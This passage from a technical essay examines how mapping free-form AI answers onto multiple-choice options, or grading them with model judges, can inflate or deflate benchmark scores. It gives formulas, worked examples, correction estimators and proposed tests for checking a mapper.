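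More importantly, an agent that can see its record when it chooses an option can do more than map its earlier answer. It can reread its observations, compare them with each option and drop that answer. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that replay separates the use of options during the search from their use at the end, but doesn't separate picking a label from further reasoning. The agent can also still use any clues in the options.

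Those clues could be worth a lot. Without the video, Gaia scored 38.3% on LVBench from the question and the options alone. Suppose it kept the 67.8% that the mapper credited and answered the remaining 32.2% at its no-video rate. It would then score

67.8 + 32.2 × 0.383 = 80.1%,

slightly more than the 79.2% it achieved with its record. The same calculation equals or exceeds Gaia's actual score on five of the six benchmarks, and falls 5 points short on Video-MME v2. It is probably too generous, because questions that a system failed in free form are likely to be harder to guess as well. But it shows that the agent could have gained most of these points without having found the right answer in the video.

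The mapper may have lost correct answers because it couldn't see what the agent meant, which would make the mapped score too low as a measure of what the agent can answer unaided. Or the agent may have gained correct answers it had never produced, which would make the replay score too high. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Options revealed after the reasoning

Raman and colleagues also revealed the options late, but their result looks like the opposite. In their two-stage runs, models reasoned before they saw the options. When a model could then reply only with a letter, its score remained a good guide to its free-form performance. Delaying the options therefore removed much of their benefit, whereas in the video experiment it removed almost none.

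Their comparison needed a correction, because a one-letter reply can lose a correct answer. The reported rate at which a model answered correctly in free form and then chose the wrong letter was 0.8% for Llama-3-8B but 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers therefore counted a question as correct if either the free-form answer or the letter was right, which they call *super-scoring*. They then calculated

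E = (A_with − A_only) − (A_S − 1/k),

where A_with is the accuracy with stem and options from the start, A_only is the accuracy in a choices-only test, A_S is the super-scored accuracy and k is the number of options. The first bracket is what the stem adds when the options are visible throughout. The second is how far the model gets above chance when it reasons before seeing them. If A_with is 90%, A_only 35% and A_S 70% on four-option questions, E is 55 − 45 = 10 points.

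All but one of the models tested this way had a positive E, which means they gained something from reasoning with the options in view, beyond what the options revealed by themselves. E is a cautious estimate of that gain because super-scoring gives the late-options run two chances at each question.

Reasoning models, by contrast, had higher super-scored accuracy with late options than ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. These models reason again at the second stage and can still eliminate options there. Raman and colleagues therefore switched off reasoning at the second stage for the Qwen3 models, which allow this. Measured this way, the Qwen3 models gained more from early options than any non-reasoning model.

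The final step explains much of the apparent disagreement. In last-step replay, an agent can see its whole record and, if it runs on a model such as o3, reasons before it chooses. Raman and colleagues found that models could still exploit late options under similar conditions. Their results suggest that replay scores should be close to ordinary multiple-choice scores, as they were in the video experiment.

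The two papers also use different standards for a trustworthy score. Piercy and colleagues call a run faithful if the agent gathered its evidence without seeing the options. Raman and colleagues ask whether the score matches what the model can do without options. A replay score can meet the first standard but fail the second.

Yan and colleagues report a similar pattern on GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered without the options, then picked one after rereading its own working. GPT-4.1 scored 6.6 points lower than when it saw the options from the start, and DeepSeek V3.1 without reasoning scored 5.1 points lower. But DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning scored 7.6 points higher. That gain is about 15 of the 198 questions, and fewer formatting failures could account for up to a third of it.

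It is still unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the final step. The tasks also differ. A calculation gives the solver a number to check against the options, while a search through a video may leave it with a vague description that fits several of them. Nobody seems to have tested the video agents with a final step that prevents further reasoning.

### The same mapper with and without the working

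No published experiment appears to give one mapper the same answers both with and without the working. Hanna and Feng come closest. In one condition, their models wrote a short free-form answer. In the other, the models reasoned first, and the same matching prompt received the full response. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model | MMLU, short answer | MMLU, full response | ARC, short answer | ARC, full response |
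|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6% | 85.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.4% | 59.7% | 70.0% | 73.6% |

Scores with the full response were higher on MMLU and mixed on ARC. But the models had also reasoned more in that condition, so their answers may have been better before mapping. This could explain all of GPT-4.1 mini's 4.2-point gain on MMLU, since reasoning raised its ordinary multiple-choice score on that benchmark by 7.3 points.

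Each model also mapped its own responses. A model that has just failed to solve a problem is less likely than a stronger outside model to repair the solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about the risk of repair. Seeing the working did not make the mapping much more stable. On MMLU, it lowered the share of questions on which the choice depended on the order of the options by about 2 percentage points for three of the models, and made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

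A cleaner test would start from one set of full responses and use a script to cut each one down to its final answer. The same outside mapper would receive both versions, with the same options and rule for abstaining. A person could then read the cases in which only the full response was mapped to the key, and check whether the working had clarified a right answer or the mapper had repaired a wrong one.

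## How mapping turns wrong answers into right ones

A mapper raises the score whenever it matches a wrong answer to the correct option, and lowers it whenever it fails to match a right answer to that option. Which effect is larger depends on the mapper, the options and how often the system is wrong.

### A formula for mapped accuracy

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, needs four quantities:

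- p, the true accuracy, meaning the share of free-form answers that are right
- s, the share of right answers that the mapper assigns to the key
- a, the share of wrong answers on which the mapper abstains
- h, the chance that a wrong answer lands on the key if the mapper does assign it to an option

A wrong answer then earns credit with probability f = (1 − a) · h, and mapped accuracy is

m = p · s + (1 − p) · f.

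This counts abstentions as wrong. Picking an option at random or dropping the question would usually add further credit.

Suppose that p = 0.40, s = 0.95, a = 0.20 and h = 0.40. Of every 100 questions, the system answers 40 correctly, and the mapper assigns 38 of those answers to the key. It abstains on 12 of the 60 wrong answers and assigns the other 48 to options, where about 19 land on the key. Mapped accuracy is

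0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.380 + 0.192 = 0.572.

The system answers 40% of the questions correctly but scores 57.2% after mapping, and about a third of the answers that earn credit are wrong (f = 0.32). If the mapper instead abstained on 90% of the wrong answers, f would fall to 0.04 and mapped accuracy to 40.4%.

Research on judges uses the same formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states it using a judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts (s here), and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects (1 − f here). With a mapper, f has two parts that an evaluator can change separately: a, which depends mainly on the instructions, and h, which depends heavily on the options.

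Mapping inflates the score when the wrong answers that reach the key outnumber the right answers that don't:

(1 − p) · f > p · (1 − s), or equivalently p < f / (f + 1 − s).

If p is above that threshold, mapping deflates the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score is too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. The threshold is 86% for the mapper that abstains on 20% of wrong answers and 44% for the one that abstains on 90%.

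| True accuracy | Mapped accuracy, a = 0.20 | Mapped accuracy, a = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 22.2% |
| 40% | 57.2% | 40.4% |
| 60% | 69.8% | 58.6% |
| 80% | 82.4% | 76.8% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 85.9% |

With the more lenient mapper, a system that never gives a right answer scores 32%. Systems also look more alike than they are, because a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12.6. The table assumes that s, a and h are the same for every system, which is unlikely. A system that writes vague answers may have a higher h than one that gives a specific number, so mapping can put systems in the wrong order.

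An unreliable mapper can still produce an accuracy close to the true one, because its two kinds of error can cancel. If p = 0.70, s = 0.80 and f = 0.47, then in every 100 questions the mapper marks 14 right answers as wrong and 14 wrong answers as right. The score is still 70%, even though 28 answers have been marked incorrectly.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of f for a real evaluation. Weidener and colleagues' system scored 48.8% with a judge and 64.4% with a mapper that could not abstain. If the judge was always right and the mapper lost no right answers, then for every 100 questions the mapper credited 15.6 of the 51.2 wrong answers, so f was about 0.30. If the mapper lost 5% of the right answers, f was about 0.35.

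### Why wrong answers land on the key so often

If a mapper placed wrong answers at random, h would be 1/k, or 25% with four options. Good distractors lower h by matching the mistakes that systems make. In the freezer item, the options are 51, 96, 153 and 204, and the key is 153. A system that skips the second step answers 204, which the mapper assigns to D, so the answer is still marked wrong.

Distractors can't catch every mistake, though. These eight all lead to answers that are not on the list:

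| Mistake | Answer | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the percentages and takes off 40% | 144 | C (153), the key |
| Takes off 25% twice | 135 | C (153), the key |
| Takes off 15% twice | 173 | C (153), the key |
| Reads 15% as 15 samples | 169 | C (153), the key |
| Ignores the discards | 180 | D (204) |
| Reads both percentages as numbers of samples | 200 | D (204) |
| Takes a quarter of 240 and stops | 60 | A (51) |
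| Reports the number discarded | 36 | A (51) |

If these mistakes were equally common, a mapper that had to pick the nearest option would assign half of them to the key. The exact share means little because the list is invented, but the pattern has a cause. A system that gets most of a calculation right often ends up fairly close to the right number, and the options are so far apart that the key is still the nearest one.

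Wider spacing between the options makes this worse. Suppose a system's wrong answers scatter around the right value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and the nearest distractors lie equally far above and below the key. A nearest-option mapper credits every answer that falls less than halfway to a distractor. It credits 38% of the wrong answers if the distractors are 25 away from the key, 68% if they are 50 away, and 95% if they are 100 away.

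A nearest-option mapper credits a huge overestimate only when the key is the largest option, which happens in one item out of k if the key is equally likely to have any rank. If the key is 153 and a system misplaces a decimal point and answers 1,530, the nearest option is 204, the largest on the list, so the answer is marked wrong. A language model doing the mapping might not use distance, though, and could choose 153 because 1,530 starts with the same digits.

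When options are in words, a distractor may be unlike any sensible answer. Piercy and colleagues give an example from EgoSchema, a benchmark of questions about everyday activities filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. The item asks which two materials someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell. The key names a paint brush and a piece of wood, while each distractor names only one thing, such as a spoon. A system that answered "a metal rod and a plastic knife" would be wrong about both materials, but its answer could still be mapped to the key, because no other option names two. Another item asks how someone worked with clay and a clay mould. Almost any answer will mention a mould, because the question does, but the key is the only option that mentions one.

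Gemini 3.6 Flash answered both items correctly without the video. It scored 47.6% on EgoSchema from the questions and options alone, where chance is 20%. A mapper that sees the same text could make the same guesses. If it guessed this way whenever an answer fitted no option well, h would be about 0.48 for those answers.

Vague answers and lists of candidates also raise h. "Somewhere between 100 and 200" is a poor answer to the freezer question, but 153 is the only option in that range. If a system writes "153 or 204, depending on whether the transferred samples count", a mapper that picks one of the two at random will choose the key half of the time, and a mapper that can work out the answer will choose it more often.

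### When the answering model does the rounding

Most of the direct evidence that answers get rounded to the nearest option comes from systems that saw the options and chose one themselves, such as the models in the atmospheric-science experiment by Ran and colleagues. The researchers describe this rounding but do not count how often it occurred.

On the 480 problems that passed their audit, only 5% to 9% of the answers outside the 5% tolerance were within 20% of the reference, depending on the model. Accepting anything within 20% would therefore have turned few of these wrong answers into right ones. A mapper that had to choose the nearest option might have turned many more, because the nearest option can be far from the model's answer.

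On the multi-part problems in the same experiment, a partly wrong answer could earn full credit without any rounding, because one correct letter was enough. Mapping can have the same effect. Suppose an item asks for the temperature and pressure at some altitude, and each option lists a pair of values. If a system gets the temperature right and the pressure wrong, its answer will still match the key best, unless a distractor combines the right temperature with a different pressure.

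Raman and colleagues found that rounding accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with the options and wrong without them. The figure varied much more among non-reasoning models, from 18% for Qwen2.5-14B to 86% for Gemma-3-12B.

These percentages are not estimates of h, because they leave out every question that the model got wrong with the options, including those where rounding would have led it to a distractor. The model also had other ways to reach the key. A reasoning model can recheck its calculation, try each option or rule some out, so it may seldom need to round.

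A separate mapper that sees neither the stem nor the working can do little of this, but if its instructions require an option, it must assign every wrong answer to one. The low figure for reasoning models is therefore no reason to trust a forced mapper. Of the behaviour seen in these experiments, rounding carries over most directly to such a mapper, and how often it turns a wrong answer into a right one depends on the options.

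Partial knowledge helps a model much less when it has to answer without options. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tested four small models on questions with and without options, and counted a wrong free-form answer as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers from three of the models, but 6% of those from the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B.

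The researchers also compared the models' internal states with typical states for each candidate answer. The right answer usually ranked first or second in near misses, compared with fourth to eighth in other wrong answers. The model could use this information when given the options, but a mapper has no access to another model's internal state. If the model writes "Lyon" and its runner-up was "Paris", the mapper receives only "Lyon".

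### Judged and mapped scores for the same answers

Piercy and colleagues scored the same free-form answers in two ways. Their mapper assigned each answer to an option or abstained, while two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, compared it with the text of the key and rated it from 0 to 100. A rating of at least 80, which the instructions describe as "mostly correct", counted as right. These are the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which watched the videos directly:

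| Benchmark | Claude judge | GPT judge | Mapped | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% | 6.9% |
| EgoSchema | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% | 5.5% |
| LVBench | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| QBench-Video | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 5.4% |
| Perception Test | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% | 9.2% |
| Video-MME v2 | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% | 10.1% |

The mapped score is higher than either judge's on every benchmark, including for the three agentic systems. The difference is modest on most benchmarks, but on EgoSchema it is 44 to 51 points. For one of the agentic systems, Active Video Perception, the Claude judge accepted 9.2% of the EgoSchema answers, while the mapper assigned 72.1% of all the system's answers there to the correct option.

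One explanation is that the mapper was too lenient. It was instructed to choose the option closest in meaning, and EgoSchema's distractors are sometimes easy to tell apart from any reasonable answer. If the judges were right about Gemini's answers and the mapper credited all the correct ones, the formula gives an h of about 0.7. Of the wrong answers that the mapper assigned to an option, about 70% would have gone to the correct one, compared with 20% under random assignment.

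Guessing from the question and options probably doesn't fully explain the mapped accuracy of 73.9%. If the mapper had matched wrong answers to the correct option 47.6% of the time, which is Gemini's accuracy without the video, mapped accuracy would have been 57% to 61%, depending on the judge. Unless the mapper was much better at guessing than Gemini, many of the answers the judges rejected must have contained something that pointed to the correct option.

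The other explanation is that the judges were too strict. EgoSchema asks for summaries of long activities, and two accurate summaries can mention different things. The judges compared answers with the key without seeing the video, so they could mistake an accurate detail that the key left out for an invented one. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that a system can lose credit when it identifies the right event in different words, although they instructed the judges to treat different phrasings as equivalent.

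The ratings support a mixture of the two explanations. Both judges gave Gemini's answers on EgoSchema an average rating of 58, on a scale where 50 means "half correct" and 60 means "major omissions or errors". With so many answers in the middle, the result depends on the cut-off the evaluator chooses. Averaged over all systems, benchmarks and judges, 45.7% of answers passed at a cut-off of 80, and 61.8% passed at 50. The average mapped score was 63.3%. Mapping was therefore about as generous, on average, as a judge that accepts half-correct answers, though the two methods may not have accepted the same answers.

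A score of 73.9% is much too high for someone who wants a full account of what happens in a video, since they would not count a half-correct summary as right, while 22.6% is probably too low for someone who only wants to know whether the system recognised the main activity. The mapped score measures how often an answer was closer to the key than to four particular alternatives, which is probably a weaker requirement than either person has in mind.

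A model judge's grades can be easier to interpret when it matches free-form answers to a reference. Chandak and colleagues found that models doing this agree closely with people, but the researchers had first removed questions too vague to grade without options. Many EgoSchema questions would be poorly suited to that kind of grading.

Mapping can also be stricter than a judge's rating. One LVBench question asks how many hostesses appear in a video. The options are 5, 1, 3 and 2, and the correct answer is 3. If a system answers 2, a mapper matches it to that option, and the answer counts as wrong. Under the judges' instructions, a count that is off by one gets a rating of 60 to 80, so the same answer could pass at the cut-off of 80.

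### When right answers don't get credit

The opposite error lowers s. If two options mean the same thing, even a perfect mapper can't always assign a right answer to the key. In another LVBench question, about which words appear on the screen, two options are "RACE TO RESCUE", but only one counts as correct. A system that reads the words correctly has an even chance of getting credit if the mapper chooses between them at random.

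The method of matching can also affect measured accuracy. Hanna and Feng compared a language model with a semantic matcher, which picks the option whose text is most similar to the answer. When the tested models saw the options, the two methods usually gave similar accuracies. When they did not see the options, accuracy fell sharply with the semantic matcher but not with the language model. The researchers suggest that answers written without the options are harder to match because they share less wording with the options.

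Other right answers are lost because of their format. The QBench-Video script that did not accept letters in parentheses gave a score of 17.3%, or about 150 right answers out of 868. But it could parse only 306 answers, and about 49% of those were right. A more tolerant extractor gave 50.8% for all 868, so nearly all of the difference between the two scores came from punctuation.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found larger failures when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models:

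- On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its response had to match the answer exactly, and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the answer. The responses were the same in both cases.
- The same benchmark stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced one while it was still reasoning, so its answers were empty. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extraction, raised its score by 85.9 points.
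- SecEval allowed five tokens per response, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The script graded the error messages, which earned 0.3% because some happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.
- On SECURE, Primus-Merged wrote explanations instead of letters, and the extractor took the first option letter it found in the text. The model scored 48 points below comparable models.

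Most of these failures happened during extraction or generation rather than mapping, since the models were answering multiple-choice questions. They would affect a mapping pipeline the same way, because a mapper can't recover an answer that the system never finished or that an earlier script discarded.

Such failures can change one model's score a lot and another's very little. The choice of extraction rule affected the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and scoring, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

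Dropping unreadable answers to avoid this problem can also inflate scores. On one task, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct. It scored 100% when the unreadable answers were dropped and 0.2% when they were counted as wrong. Under the standardised pipeline, it scored 70.9%.

Severe deflation is easy to notice, because a capable model that scores 0.3% on a multiple-choice test has almost certainly had a technical fault. Inflation from mapping is harder to notice because it produces believable scores, such as 57.2% for a system whose true accuracy is 40%. A mapper that must always choose an option can even hide a technical fault. If it received only error messages on a four-option benchmark, it would still score around 25% by guessing, and more if the options themselves revealed some of the answers.

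## Checking a mapper before using its scores

An evaluator can detect inflation from mapping by testing the mapper on answers whose correct result is already clear. Seven tests cover the main faults, and the evaluator can run the first five before the system has answered any questions.

| Test | What a sound mapper does | What a failure suggests | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank answer or refusal | Abstains | It has to pick an option, or answers the question itself | Proposal, with similar published tests |
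| Answer to a different question | Abstains | It uses the stem or its option priors | Proposal |
| Known wrong answer | Picks the matching distractor or, if there is none, abstains | Its standard for a match is too loose | Published |
| Right answer in other words | Picks the key | Its standard is too strict, or it only compares wording | Published |
| Right answer, with the key removed from the options | Abstains | It picks the closest option | Proposal |
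| Same answer, options shuffled | Picks the same text | It favours certain positions, or the answer is too vague | Published |
| Same answer, second mapper | Picks the same option | The score depends on the choice of mapper | Published |

The proposals appear to have no direct precedent, so there are no published results to compare with.

### Running the tests

A blank answer contains no information, so any option the mapper returns for it can't have come from the answer. Some scripts never pass blanks to a model, though. Piercy and colleagues, for example, give an empty answer a zero without sending it to the judge. The test should therefore also include "I don't know", refusals and error messages.

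Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) included cases like these in the test data for *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*. They collected real model responses to three sets of multiple-choice questions, and four annotators marked those that chose no option or more than one. These made up 3% of the responses to ARC's science questions and 22% of those to MMLU-Pro.

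For the second test, the evaluator can give the mapper each question with the key of an unrelated question as the answer. Suppose the mapper assigns 120 of 200 such answers to an option. With four options, about 30 should be assigned to the correct one by chance. If 60 are, something other than the answer is influencing the mapper. The evaluator can then repeat the test without the stem. If the number falls to about 30, the mapper was using the stem. If it stays near 60, the keys look more likely than the other options even without the stem.

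The known wrong answers used to check a mapper should include some that match a wrong option and some that match no option. In the freezer item, where the options are 51, 96, 153 and 204 and the key is 153, the mapper should assign 204 to option D and give 144 no match. Both kinds are needed because a mapper can handle the first perfectly and still mark every answer of the second kind as correct.

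Paraphrased correct answers test for the opposite error, where the mapper marks a correct answer as wrong. Yan and colleagues' test with expert explanations, described earlier, is a published example. A language model can write the paraphrases, but some will change the original meaning. Stroligo and colleagues had a model rephrase template responses for their training data and discarded the quarter of the results least similar to the originals.

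To remove the key, the evaluator gives the mapper the answer 153 and only the options 51, 96 and 204. A mapper that picks the closest option will choose 204. Yu and colleagues similarly added or removed options in half of the lettered questions used to train their extractor, but they did so to make the training data more varied.

Another check is to remove the distractor that matches a model's wrong answer. If the model answers 204, and removing that option leaves 51, 96 and the correct answer, 153, a closest-option mapper picks 153 and credits the wrong answer. This shows how the mapper would have scored the answer if the question's author had not anticipated that mistake.

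Hanna and Feng published a version of the shuffling test, in which rotating the options changed many mappings. The test is easier to interpret if the evaluator first runs it with the exact text of the correct option as the answer. The mapper is at fault if its choice changes for that answer. If its choice changes only for vague answers, those answers may not determine an option.

Comparing a mapper with a second one, preferably from another developer, gives a minimum error rate for the worse of the two. If they disagree on 8% of answers, at least one is wrong on each of those answers, so the worse one is wrong on at least 4% of all answers. Agreement proves much less, because two mappers with the same loose instructions will both wrongly assign 144 to option C.

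### Estimating s and f from labelled answers

These tests can show that a mapper is faulty, but not how much the fault changes a real score. Real wrong answers are usually closer to the key than answers to unrelated questions are, and real right answers may be messier than paraphrases. To measure the effect on the score, the evaluator needs people to label a sample of the system's own answers.

The sample should be random. People mark each free-form answer as right or wrong without seeing which option the mapper chose, because a plausible match could sway them. The evaluator then calculates s, the share of right answers that the mapper assigned to the key, and f, the share of wrong answers that it assigned to the key.

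Suppose people label 250 answers and find 100 right and 150 wrong. The mapper assigned 95 of the right ones and 48 of the wrong ones to the key. Then s = 95/100 = 0.95 and f = 48/150 = 0.32.

The evaluator should improve the mapper's instructions on a different sample from the one used to check the mapper, because the instructions would otherwise fit the checking sample unusually well.

### Correcting the score

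The formula for mapped accuracy, m = p · s + (1 − p) · f, can be solved for the true accuracy p:

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, and the same algebra works for mappers. If the mapped accuracy on the full benchmark is 0.572, then

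p = (0.572 − 0.32)/(0.95 − 0.32) = 0.252/0.63 = 0.40.

The numerator subtracts the credit the system would get if all its answers were wrong. The denominator is the chance that a right answer gets credit minus the chance that a wrong answer does.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the estimate becomes unstable when s − f is small. An error of one point in m becomes an error of 1/(s − f) points in p, which is 1.6 points here but would be 10 points if s = 0.95 and f = 0.85. If s and f are equal, the mapper credits right and wrong answers equally often, so m doesn't depend on the true accuracy and no correction can recover that accuracy from it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that s is greater than f.

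On EgoSchema, the video benchmark where Piercy and colleagues' judges and mapper disagreed most, f would be about 0.66 for Gemini 3.6 Flash if the Claude judge were always right and the mapper lost no right answers. A one-point error in the mapped score would then become a three-point error in the corrected score.

The estimator can also return impossible values, such as a negative p when m is 0.30 and f is 0.32. A slightly negative value may be due to sampling error, but a strongly negative one probably means that f came from answers unlike the ones being scored.

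### Whether the correction is worth using

People marked 100 of the 250 answers in the labelled sample as right, which already gives an estimate of 40% for the true accuracy. The correction is useful only if it gives a more accurate estimate, and it may not, because errors in s and f carry over into the result.

There is a second way to combine the labels with the mapped scores. In the sample, the mapper assigned 143 answers to the key, of which 95, or 66.4%, were right. Of the other 107 answers, 5, or 4.7%, were right. Applying these rates to the full benchmark gives

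0.572 × 0.664 + 0.428 × 0.047 = 0.40.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes an estimator of this kind, which uses the human labels to estimate how often each type of verdict from the judge is right. This method doesn't divide by s − f, so a lenient mapper harms the estimate less.

The table compares the three approaches for a system with a true accuracy of 40%, given 250 labelled answers and 2,000 others scored only by the mapper. The figures are standard errors (the typical size of the random error), calculated for s = 0.95.

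| Method | Lenient mapper (f = 0.32) | Strict mapper (f = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Accuracy within each verdict | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |

With the lenient mapper, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 48%. That is less precise than the human labels alone, even though the estimate uses 2,000 more answers. With the strict mapper, the estimate is clearly more precise than those labels. An evaluator with a poor mapper would often do better to improve the mapper's instructions than to correct its scores.

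Most of the uncertainty in the lenient case comes from f, so labelling more wrong answers would help more than labelling more right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a procedure for dividing the labelling between the two groups to shorten the confidence interval.

### Why each system needs its own f

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is attractive mainly because an evaluator could measure s and f once and then correct the scores of many systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every system. That is a strong assumption for a mapper, because f depends on what a system's wrong answers look like.

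Here are three invented systems, all with s = 0.95. The evaluator measures f for system A and uses it to correct all three.

| System | True accuracy | True f | Mapped accuracy | Corrected with f = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.32 | 57.2% | 40.0% |
| B, whose mistakes usually match a distractor | 50% | 0.15 | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| C, which gives vague answers | 40% | 0.50 | 68.0% | 57.1% |

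System B is the best of the three but comes last before and after the correction. The correction increases C's lead over A from 11 points to 17, although the two are equally accurate.

Judges do treat systems differently. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, the judge was a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the ten models tested. It gave that model's free-text answers less credit than human reviewers did, and the shortfall was larger than for any other model. Measuring such an error is more reliable than guessing its direction, since one might have expected the judge to favour the model it was based on.

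### What comparisons with human readers have found

Most published checks concern extractors. Mapping is harder, so the error rates of mappers may well be higher.

In 2024, a language model could be much worse than a simple script at extracting answers from responses. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, checked 1,809 responses from 26 small models by hand. Their script extracted the answer correctly from 95% of them, and ChatGPT from 66.4%. With an earlier prompt, ChatGPT had sometimes answered the original question instead of extracting the other model's answer.

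Current models are far better at following such instructions, so the 66.4% is mainly of historical interest. The habit of answering the question instead of mapping the response is still worth testing for, because a strong model that does this usually gets the question right, which raises the score, whereas a weak model often gets it wrong, which adds noise.

A rule also did well in Stroligo and colleagues' 2026 comparison, where it outperformed even the best of the small neural classifiers trained for the task. The rule calculates the fraction of each option's words that appear in the response, picks the option with the highest fraction, and returns "none" if there is a tie or no match.

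This result probably doesn't carry over to free-form answers, which share less wording with the options. The researchers also discarded the responses their annotators disagreed on. These were fewer than 10% of the responses but probably included the hardest ones.

A trained extractor can do very well on one test and badly on another. The best version of xFinder, Yu and colleagues' extractor, correctly extracted the answer from 95% of responses on tasks it had not been trained on. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several extraction methods with human readings of 1,000 responses. Rules often gave models too little credit, while extractors based on language models made systematic errors. When a response contradicted itself or gave several answers, xFinder marked it as invalid in only 1.9% to 10.9% of cases. When a response listed the options without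 choosing one, xFinder often picked one itself. This is the closest published equivalent of the blank-answer test, and xFinder failed it even though it had a "no valid answer" label.

Yu and colleagues' results also show why an evaluator should check the extracted option as well as the right-or-wrong verdict. OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation framework, correctly extracted the chosen option from 74.4% of responses but reached the correct verdict on 88.7%. Verdict accuracy is higher because some extraction errors don't change the score. If a system chooses B, the extractor reads D, and the key is C, the answer is marked wrong either way. On a stronger system, which chooses the key more often, the same extractor would make more errors that change the score.

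### A judge that hid most of a language gap

The multilingual experiment in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* (October 2026) is the clearest recent example of a failed check. Ten open models answered questions from three benchmarks in six languages, and a 14-billion-parameter judge marked the answers. The researchers sampled 1,080 responses before the judge had finished, and rated them without seeing its verdicts.

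On the two free-text benchmarks, the judge was slightly too strict, accepting 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points fewer answers than the reviewers. On MMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions, it was far too lenient, accepting 66.0% of the answers while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. It credited 47% of the answers the reviewers marked wrong, including 55 in which the model had chosen the wrong option.

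In an earlier trial on 1,440 MMMLU responses, this judge had a balanced accuracy of 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that accepts nearly every right answer can reach about 75% while crediting almost half of the wrong ones, so evaluators should report s and f separately.

The script that replaced the judge compares the chosen letter with the key. It agreed with the reviewers' judgement of the chosen option on 98.1% of responses, but with their judgement of the whole answer on only 85.6%. Most of the difference came from responses that chose the right option but gave a wrong justification. The people labelling a sample therefore have to agree in advance on what counts as right. The researchers finalised the extraction rules after the ratings were complete, so the script might do slightly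 worse on new responses.

The choice of scorer changed the study's main result. Models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when the script graded the answers, and 3.8 points higher when the judge did.

The judge was probably more lenient towards wrong answers to Hindi questions. The reviewers' figures imply that it accepted about 96% of correct answers (s) and 47% of wrong ones (f) overall. If those rates had applied equally in both languages, the judge would have shrunk the 19.8-point gap by about half, to roughly 10 points, but the gap it reported was smaller than that. A correction using one overall f would therefore have recovered less than half of the gap. Some of the 19.8 points may not reflect the models' ability, because the reviewers found serious translation defects in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi questions they audited.

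### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

Evaluators often run a scoring script several times and report how little the result changes. This is a useful check for random variation but not for accuracy, because a script that always returns option A would also give the same result every time.

Piercy and colleagues repeated the scoring three times for 77 results. The standard deviation between runs had a median of 0.03 percentage points and never exceeded 0.65. Replacing one judge with the other on the same answers changed the accuracy by up to 11.9 points, and neither judge was consistently stricter.

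The pass mark, the lowest rating that counts as correct, mattered even more. For a typical set of answers, about 80% of the judges' ratings were neither 0 nor 100. The table shows how the average gap between multiple-choice and free-form accuracy depends on the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Free-form accuracy | Gap to multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.8% | 13.0 points |
| 60 | 59.6% | 15.2 points |
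| 70 | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| 80 | 45.7% | 29.1 points |
| 90 | 32.5% | 42.2 points |

A reader could conclude from the same answers that withholding the options lowers a system's score by 13 points or by 42, depending on the pass mark. The researchers chose a pass mark of 80 in advance, which at least prevented them from picking the one that gave the most striking result.

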